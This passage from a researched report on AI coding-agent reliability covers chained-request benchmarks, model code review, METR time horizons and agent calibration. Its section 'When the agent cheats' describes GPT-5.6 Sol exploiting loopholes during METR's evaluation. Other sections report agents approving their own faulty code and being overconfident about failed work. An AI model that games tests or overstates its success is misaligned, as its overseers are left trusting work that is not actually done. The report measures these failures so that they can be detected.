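In a well-run project, the tests for request 8 would have stayed in the repository and failed as soon as the agent broke the decorators. Cuadron and Gupta tried something similar in their comparison of agent and human code. When they let the agent run the hidden tests from earlier requests, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with usable data.

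A gain of 4 points per request compounds over a long job. Cutting the failure rate from 6 to 2 percent would raise the chance of completing 20 requests in a row without a failure from 29 to 67 percent. The visible tests also revealed names and conventions that the next request relied on, so only part of the gain came from preventing regressions. Still, teams that keep good tests for every feature should see fewer of these failures than occurred in BOBA-Bench.

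Only 27 percent of the tests that failed during a chain of requests ever passed again, and most of those did so within one or two requests.

### Asking another model to review

A second agent could check each change before the next request arrives. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. The reviewers could write and run tests, but they weren't told which model had written the code.

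The models correctly judged whether an implementation was right or wrong 53 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 approved most code, including 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct implementations. GPT-6 Astra rejected wrong and correct code at almost the same rate.

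Claude Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, had a detection rate of about 23 percent and rejected 8 percent of correct code. It gave the right verdict on both members of a pair only 19 percent of the time.

Each GPT model also accepted 68 to 82 percent of its own wrong implementations but only 37 to 52 percent of those written by other models, even with the models' names removed. A model that reviews its own work may well repeat the misreading that caused the mistake.

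This test was hard because the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already accepted it, so few obvious mistakes remained. A reviewer of ordinary work would see more errors that are easy to spot and would catch a larger share overall. But the mistakes in this sample are the ones that go uncaught when agents work alone.

### What one message recovers

Cuadron and Gupta also tested how much an agent can repair once it knows something is wrong. After a silent miss, they told the agent only that outside verification had failed and let it try once more.

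In the long-conversation version, five models repaired 29 to 45 percent of their misses this way. After a repair, the next request failed about as rarely as after a verified success. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code, without the message, didn't help.

Telling the agents which tests had failed raised the repair rate from about 30 percent to 46 percent for GPT-5.6 and 47 percent for Kimi K3. Repeating the bare message, without the test names, achieved the same repair rate but took about three rounds. Even after eight rounds, more than 40 percent of the misses remained.

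Cuadron and Gupta then ran all ten models through the full benchmark with one message and one repair attempt after each failed request, except the last. Average chain completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the models it was too small to distinguish from chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. In these runs the agent began each repair in a new conversation, so it had to work out what its own code did before fixing it.

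The messages came from the hidden tests, so they were always right about whether a test had failed. A shop owner trying out each new feature would miss some faults and complain about some things that work. When GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were wrongly told that one in ten of their correct submissions had failed, chain completion fell by at most 2 points, because about 98 percent of the needless repair attempts left the work correct. When they were told this about half of their correct submissions, most of the benefit of the messages disappeared.

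Review helps little if it misses most mistakes. Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed every request and caught 23 percent of the mistakes, and the agent repaired 40 percent of those. Only about one mistake in eleven would get fixed. A failure rate of 5 percent per request would fall to about 4.5 percent, and the chance of completing 20 requests in a row without a failure would rise from 36 to 39 percent. The low detection rate limits the improvement most, because the agent can't repair a mistake until someone notices it.

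### Limits of BOBA-Bench

All the projects are in Python, and many are small. The median project had 424 lines of code when its first chain began. The requests in a chain also depend on one another less than the word "chain" suggests. In the median chain, the longest sequence of requests that used one another's code was six requests long.

Hidden tests are the only standard of success, and they don't measure whether the code is readable, secure or what a user would have wanted. They can also be unfair. An AI judge reran 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. The agents' real failure rate is therefore probably somewhat below 3 to 6 percent per request.

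Language models wrote and checked the requests, and no human has reviewed them yet. In trials before the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 failed to solve a fifth of the requests, even starting from the developers' code and with up to 16 attempts between them. That is hard to reconcile with a 95 percent success rate on single requests. But agents in the chains passed those same requests only 1 to 4 percentage points less often than the other requests, perhaps because Cuadron and Gupta had many of the request texts rewritten after the trials.

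### Other benchmarks with successive requests

Other benchmarks also make agents build on their own work, but their scores aren't comparable because the benchmarks differ in what happens after a failure.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs the programming agent with a second agent, the "architect", which reads the tests that still fail and writes up to five new requirements for the programming agent. This repeats for up to 20 rounds, so a failure in one round can become an instruction in the next. Even with this feedback, most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the 100 tasks without ever breaking a working test. Only two models, both Claude Opus, managed more than half.

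In SlopCodeBench, agents build programs from scratch and then repeatedly extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems with 196 checkpoints in total, and it also measures how bloated and disorganised the code becomes. Cuadron and Gupta list it among the benchmarks in which later tasks build on an agent's earlier work. Some other benchmarks stop at the first failure, so they don't show how an unnoticed mistake affects later work.

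*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which is closest to BOBA-Bench, tested agents on 98 larger tasks from seven projects. The agent submits each task once, a separate container grades a copy, and the agent continues from its own code, including any mistakes. Scores fell from over 80 percent on isolated tasks to at most 38 percent in sequence. These scores include partial credit, and no agent fully completed more than about 13 percent of the tasks.

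Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. But the way they failed resembles the regressions in BOBA-Bench. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady pace throughout a sequence, while the damage to existing features built up faster than they could repair it.

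## How long a task can an agent finish at 50, 80 or 99 percent success?

The best coding agents of late 2026 succeed on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a full working week. They reach 80 percent success on tasks that take that person probably 4 to 10 hours. Nobody has measured the task length for 99 percent success, but plausible estimates for one agent from early 2026 range from 20 seconds to 10 minutes.

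The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. Time horizons show how success falls as a single task gets longer, whereas BOBA-Bench showed how it falls as requests accumulate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

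The suite that METR used in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals do the tasks against the clock, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.
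2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid time for how long a human takes on 29 percent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

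The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale of task length. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives a formula that amounts to this:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

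OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 26 percent chance of finishing an 8-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR times people who are new to the task, so for the mug shop, two hours is how long a freelancer who has never seen the shop's code would need. The developer who wrote the code might need far less time.

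An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its 50 percent horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest figures

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50 percent horizon, at 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 11 hours 59 minutes. By then, the test suite had few tasks left that were hard for the agents. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

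METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Earlier models' 80 percent horizons were a tenth to a quarter as long as their 50 percent horizons. If GPT-6 Astra is similar, a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent implies 4 to 10 hours at 80 percent.

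The models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore applies to work with a clear specification and an automatic test of success, and much of a software team's work has neither.

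Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is loose because Naam used horizons extrapolated from a general index of model ability and each company defines tasks and success in its own way. Some gap is unsurprising, though, because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running a test.

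### How solid are these numbers?

The growth rate is much more certain than any particular model's horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. About 15 percent of the tasks are public, and when METR left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

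The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this would cut the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent.

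Another correction raises the horizons. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look quick. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because an error that scales all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate.

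Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon doubles every few months, so a factor of two hardly matters to someone tracking AI progress, but it matters more to a team deciding whether to give an agent a four-hour job today.

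### If agents had a half-life

Even a perfectly measured 50 percent horizon would be of little use to a team that needs 99 percent success, unless there were a rule for converting one into the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed one. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got, and any failure ends the attempt. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50 percent horizon:

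success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task.

Taking logarithms gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, because ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) is 0.32. An agent with an 80 percent chance of finishing each of three stretches has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, chance of finishing all three. The 90 percent horizon is about one seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth (0.0145). Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

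The published pairs don't fit this very well. The GPT-5 and o3 figures appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running series of notes on METR's results, and the Opus 4.6 figures follow from METR's March note.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the half-life model held | Published 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
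| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord had only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair and judged it to be within the margin of error, which was reasonable at the time. Part of the mismatch in the first three rows comes from a mistake in METR's fitting, which until March 2026 made the curves too shallow and generally lowered the 80 percent horizons. But the Opus 4.6 figures, which were produced after the correction, fit worst.

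All four AI models fail more short tasks and fewer long ones than the half-life model predicts. For GPT-5, the half-life model predicts 88 percent success on 25-minute tasks, compared with 80 percent on METR's curve, and 9 percent on 8-hour tasks, compared with 26 percent. A team that divides an agent's 50 percent horizon by three, expecting 80 percent success, will therefore assign it tasks that are too long for that success rate.

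People depart even further from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 1.5 hours, their success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be 0.4 percent, although Ord put this prediction at about 6 percent.

### Do agents get safer as they go?

One explanation is that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task, perhaps because the early decisions are the risky ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews the later tests. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton got 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then changed position and concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a half-life.

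Zhao argues that the data can't support this conclusion either. METR's curve compares different tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard ones distorts it, as it did the compounding formula. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Across the whole set, its 50 percent horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 20 minutes, which almost exactly match o3's figures. The failure rate seems to decline even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

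METR's data provide good evidence that tasks differ this much. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's attempts at a task were independent and its chance of success depended only on the task's length, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share in the data was 83 percent.

Zhao used these repeated attempts to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. Zhao found no sign that the failure rate declined, and for several of the best models it seemed to rise. In METR's newer data, this apparent rise disappeared for all ten of the best models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

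It also depends on the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task on its own. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next step. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573 of 800. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when 48 steps opened a 96-step chain. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest single cause.

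When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of an arithmetic chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task. Arithmetic chains are very different from software work, but the result suggests that splitting a long job can help if someone checks the work done before the split.

### Why nobody can read off a 99 percent horizon

METR's formula will produce a 99 percent horizon for any agent, but METR doesn't publish one. The figure would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve, as these calculations for Claude Opus 4.6 show:

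| Assumption | Implied 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | about 20 seconds |
| The same kind of curve, with one slope shared by all models | about 2 minutes |
| Ord's half-life, starting from the 50% horizon | about 10 minutes |

The shared slope is the best supported of the three. It predicted results on held-out tasks most accurately in METR's tests, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it beat the standard curve on nearly all their measures. The standard curve also implausibly gives GPT-5 a longer 99 percent horizon, about 30 seconds, than Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent horizon is five times as long. But none of this evidence shows that the shared slope is right at 99 percent.

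Much of the trouble comes from agents occasionally failing very short tasks. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so fitting it to data that includes the failures flattens the whole curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

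If an agent fails 2 percent of even the most trivial tasks, it has no 99 percent horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed 99 percent of the time. METR tried a version of the curve with a built-in failure rate of half a percent, roughly what some research finds for people doing trivial tasks. This version fitted the data about as well as the standard curve, so the fit doesn't show whether agents have a minimum failure rate or how high it is.

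More short tasks would help measure 99 percent success, because the suite has only 66 very short ones, and an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent would fail fewer than one of them per round on average. Repeating the same tasks adds little when the agent passes every attempt or fails every attempt on most of them. METR adds that very short tasks are hard to design and that reliable human times for them are hard to get.

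Faulty tasks also limit how high a success rate a benchmark can measure. If the grading program for one task in 50 rejects correct answers, a perfect agent scores 98 percent. This barely affects a measurement at the 50 percent level, but at 99 percent the faulty tasks alone cause twice as many failures as the threshold allows. Benchmarks often have faults on this scale. In BOBA-Bench, unfair hidden tests caused about a sixth of all failures. At that rate, if an agent appeared to fail 5 percent of requests, nearly one percentage point would be due to the tests.

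METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at 50 and 80 percent. If they do, and the half-life ratio holds, agents' 99 percent horizon would reach today's 50 percent horizon after about six doublings, or 22 months at the current pace. The measured 80 percent horizons suggest that the real gap between the 50 and 99 percent horizons is wider than that ratio implies, so reaching it would take longer.

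### When the agent cheats

All these calculations assume that the agent really completed each task recorded as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the agent breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the treatment of those attempts changed the result enormously. R&D World reports METR's figures:

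| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours |

Leaving the attempts out discards data from several of the longest tasks. Some of these were the most informative tasks in the suite, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, from Transformer. With so few long tasks left, the curve could cross 50 percent at almost any task length. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do.

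The low figure could understate the model's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to finish the task without it. The high figure counts every successful shortcut as skill. For a team that wants to stop checking the agent's work, ability matters less than whether the work is sound. An agent that games the tests produces work that looks finished but isn't, so the low figure, 11.3 hours, is the most useful of the three.

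Even that figure depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review whatever gets flagged. Any cheating they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. A company without such a review would see only that the tests passed.

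## Does an agent succeed every time, and does it know when it will fail?

Coding agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and they are bad at recognizing which attempts have failed. In a February 2026 test, three agents solved 22 to 35 percent of their tasks but estimated their average chance of success at 61 to 77 percent.

Success rates and time horizons average over many tasks and attempts, so they don't measure whether an agent succeeds every time or knows when it will fail. Two agents with the same average can therefore need very different amounts of checking.

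### Two agents that average 80 percent

Suppose the mug shop tries two agents on the same 100 jobs. Agent A always fails the same 20 jobs and always completes the other 80. Agent B has an 80 percent chance of completing any given job. Both have a pass@1 of 80 percent, but they differ on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds, and on pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

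| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% (1 − 0.2^5) |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% (0.8^5) |

If Agent A's failures all involve the payment system, for example, the owner can give those 20 jobs to a person and leave the other 80 unchecked. This doesn't work for Agent B, which will still fail about 16 of the remaining 80 jobs whichever 20 a person takes over. If the same job repeats every night, Agent A will either always succeed or always fail, and the owner finds out which on the first night. Agent B has only a 21 percent chance of succeeding every night for a week.

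Agent A's advantage depends on its failures having something recognisable in common. Most software jobs are new, so if the 20 failures look just like the 80 successes, the owner can't tell which group the next job will fall into.

### Measuring pass@k and pass^k

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the standard estimators. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then for that task:

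pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56 ÷ 252, or 22 percent. Every choice of five includes at least one success, so pass@5 is 100 percent.

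Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power is simpler, but it overestimates pass^5 on average. With ten runs per task, Agent B's estimate would average about 41 percent instead of the true 33. The estimator above averages 33, but it needs at least k runs and gives zero whenever fewer than k succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, uses the simpler method because of these limits.

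Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three open-weight models. These are the results for two of them:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

Both models resemble Agent A more than Agent B, since they solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. But five runs would still include both successes and failures on 27 percent of tasks for Devstral-2 and 37 percent for DeepSWE.

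Some variation remained at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model produce the most likely next word every time. In one pair of runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the wording differed slightly. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

This variation also makes it harder to compare agents. An agent's score on the full benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

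### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, set out to measure reliability separately from the success rate. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs at the same task all succeed or all fail |
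| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much of the success rate survives tool errors and timeouts |
| | Environment | How much survives changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the request |
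| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the result (1 minus the mean squared gap) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

Outcome consistency uses p, the share of a task's runs that succeeded:

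outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. Agent A would score 1, and Agent B would score 0.36 with enough runs. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, Agent B would average 0.49, because a few runs often have the same result by chance.

Comparing every pair of runs avoids this problem. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) scores the similarity of each pair of outputs from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For pass-or-fail results, twice the share of pairs that agree, minus 1, averages 0.36 for Agent B, however few runs there are. The paper also formally tests whether the average similarity is below 1. But a single pair that differs already rules out perfect consistency, so the average and its margin of error are more useful than the test result.

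A second test examines whether rewording a request changes what the agent does:

difference = similarity among original runs + similarity among reworded runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If the rewording makes no difference, the result should be close to zero. Raj and colleagues applied their methods to SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, and found that agents that coped with rewording were still brittle when the task itself changed. In SWE-bench, these changes included renaming functions and variables. A different sequence of actions isn't necessarily worse, though, since there are often several good ways to fix a bug.

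### Did reliability keep up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, neither of which is a coding benchmark. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used only the 26 airline tasks left after an earlier check for errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The study also ran the tasks with reworded requests, changed data formats or tools that were made to fail. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

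Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online. As of November 25, 2026, the newest models it covered were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. The tracker counts failing every time as consistent, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency even though it succeeds at only 16.7 percent of tasks.

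The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, accuracy rises from 16.7 to 74.6 percent, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference is smaller if we compare how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The highest-ranked agent's failure rate is 70 percent lower than the lowest-ranked agent's, and its reliability shortfall is 58 percent lower.

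Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, acknowledge that slower progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow. A straight line through their earlier results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, which they put at 99.9 to 99.999 percent for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

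### Why discrimination matters more than calibration

If an agent could tell which of its jobs had gone wrong, a person would need to check only those. Two of the Princeton metrics bear on this. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

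Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A tie usually counts as half, as in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026). A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose two more agents each do 100 jobs for the shop and fail 20. Agent C reports 80 percent confidence in every job. Agent D reports 90 percent confidence in 25 jobs, of which 18 fail, and 99 percent in the other 75, of which 2 fail. The owner has time to check 25 jobs.

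| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Failures caught by checking 25 jobs | about 5 | 18 |
| Failures left | about 15 | 2 |

Agent C's confidence is exactly right on average, but it doesn't show which jobs to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant estimate. Agent D is far too confident, but the owner can check the jobs it rates lowest. The owner can also use Agent D's track record to correct its calibration, by learning that "90 percent" really means 28 percent. Recalibrating Agent C can't improve its discrimination, because all its scores are the same.

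On Princeton's tracker, agents score between 0.54 and 0.75 on discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent, at 80 percent accuracy, has one of the two lowest discrimination scores, 0.54. Calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, has improved in recent models and reaches 0.93, but that doesn't help anyone choose what to check.

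An agent may get a good discrimination score only because it recognises hard tasks, so *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also compares successes and failures at the same task. Recognising hard tasks would be enough to divide up Agent A's work, but it would not help with Agent B, whose tasks are all equally hard.

### How confident are coding agents?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during the run and after reading the finished change. In a variant of the last review, it was told to look for bugs first. The estimating agents had read-only access, so they couldn't see test results.

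| | Actual success | Estimate after review | Discrimination before the work | After review | After bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Across all the methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70 percent or more. Seeing the finished work didn't help. The models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the agent had written anything, though with only 100 tasks, that difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues describe a case in which the model first gave a 45 percent chance of success, citing a detail it would have trouble finding out. It raised the estimate to 82 percent after reading a plausible-looking solution, which failed.

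Confidence fell during 97 percent of Claude's tasks and 71 percent of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A team that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would stop runs that would have succeeded as well as those that would have failed.

Asking the models to look for bugs before giving their estimates made the estimates less overconfident. GPT's estimates all fell by about the same amount, and an ordinary statistical correction improved their calibration much more. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, which would mean they had become better at telling the two apart, but the sample was too small to be sure.

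Even a discrimination score of 0.64 is little help in deciding which jobs to check. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 jobs, and its confidence scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Checking the 20 jobs with the lowest confidence would then catch six or seven failures, compared with about four if the 20 were chosen at random.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from unfair hidden tests that reject correct work. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved after they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. But faulty tests would have to be extremely common to explain a gap of 34 to 55 percentage points.

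### Reliability on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) studied how reliability changes with task length. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks were grouped into four lengths, from under 5 minutes of human work to more than 2 hours. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs.

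They propose four measures:

- The **reliability decay curve** shows how pass^k changes as tasks get longer.
- The **variance amplification factor** divides the variance in results on long tasks by the variance on short ones.
- The **graceful degradation score** gives partial credit for the parts of a task that an agent completes.
- The **meltdown onset point** is the step at which an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorderly, judged by the mix of tools in a sliding window of five steps.

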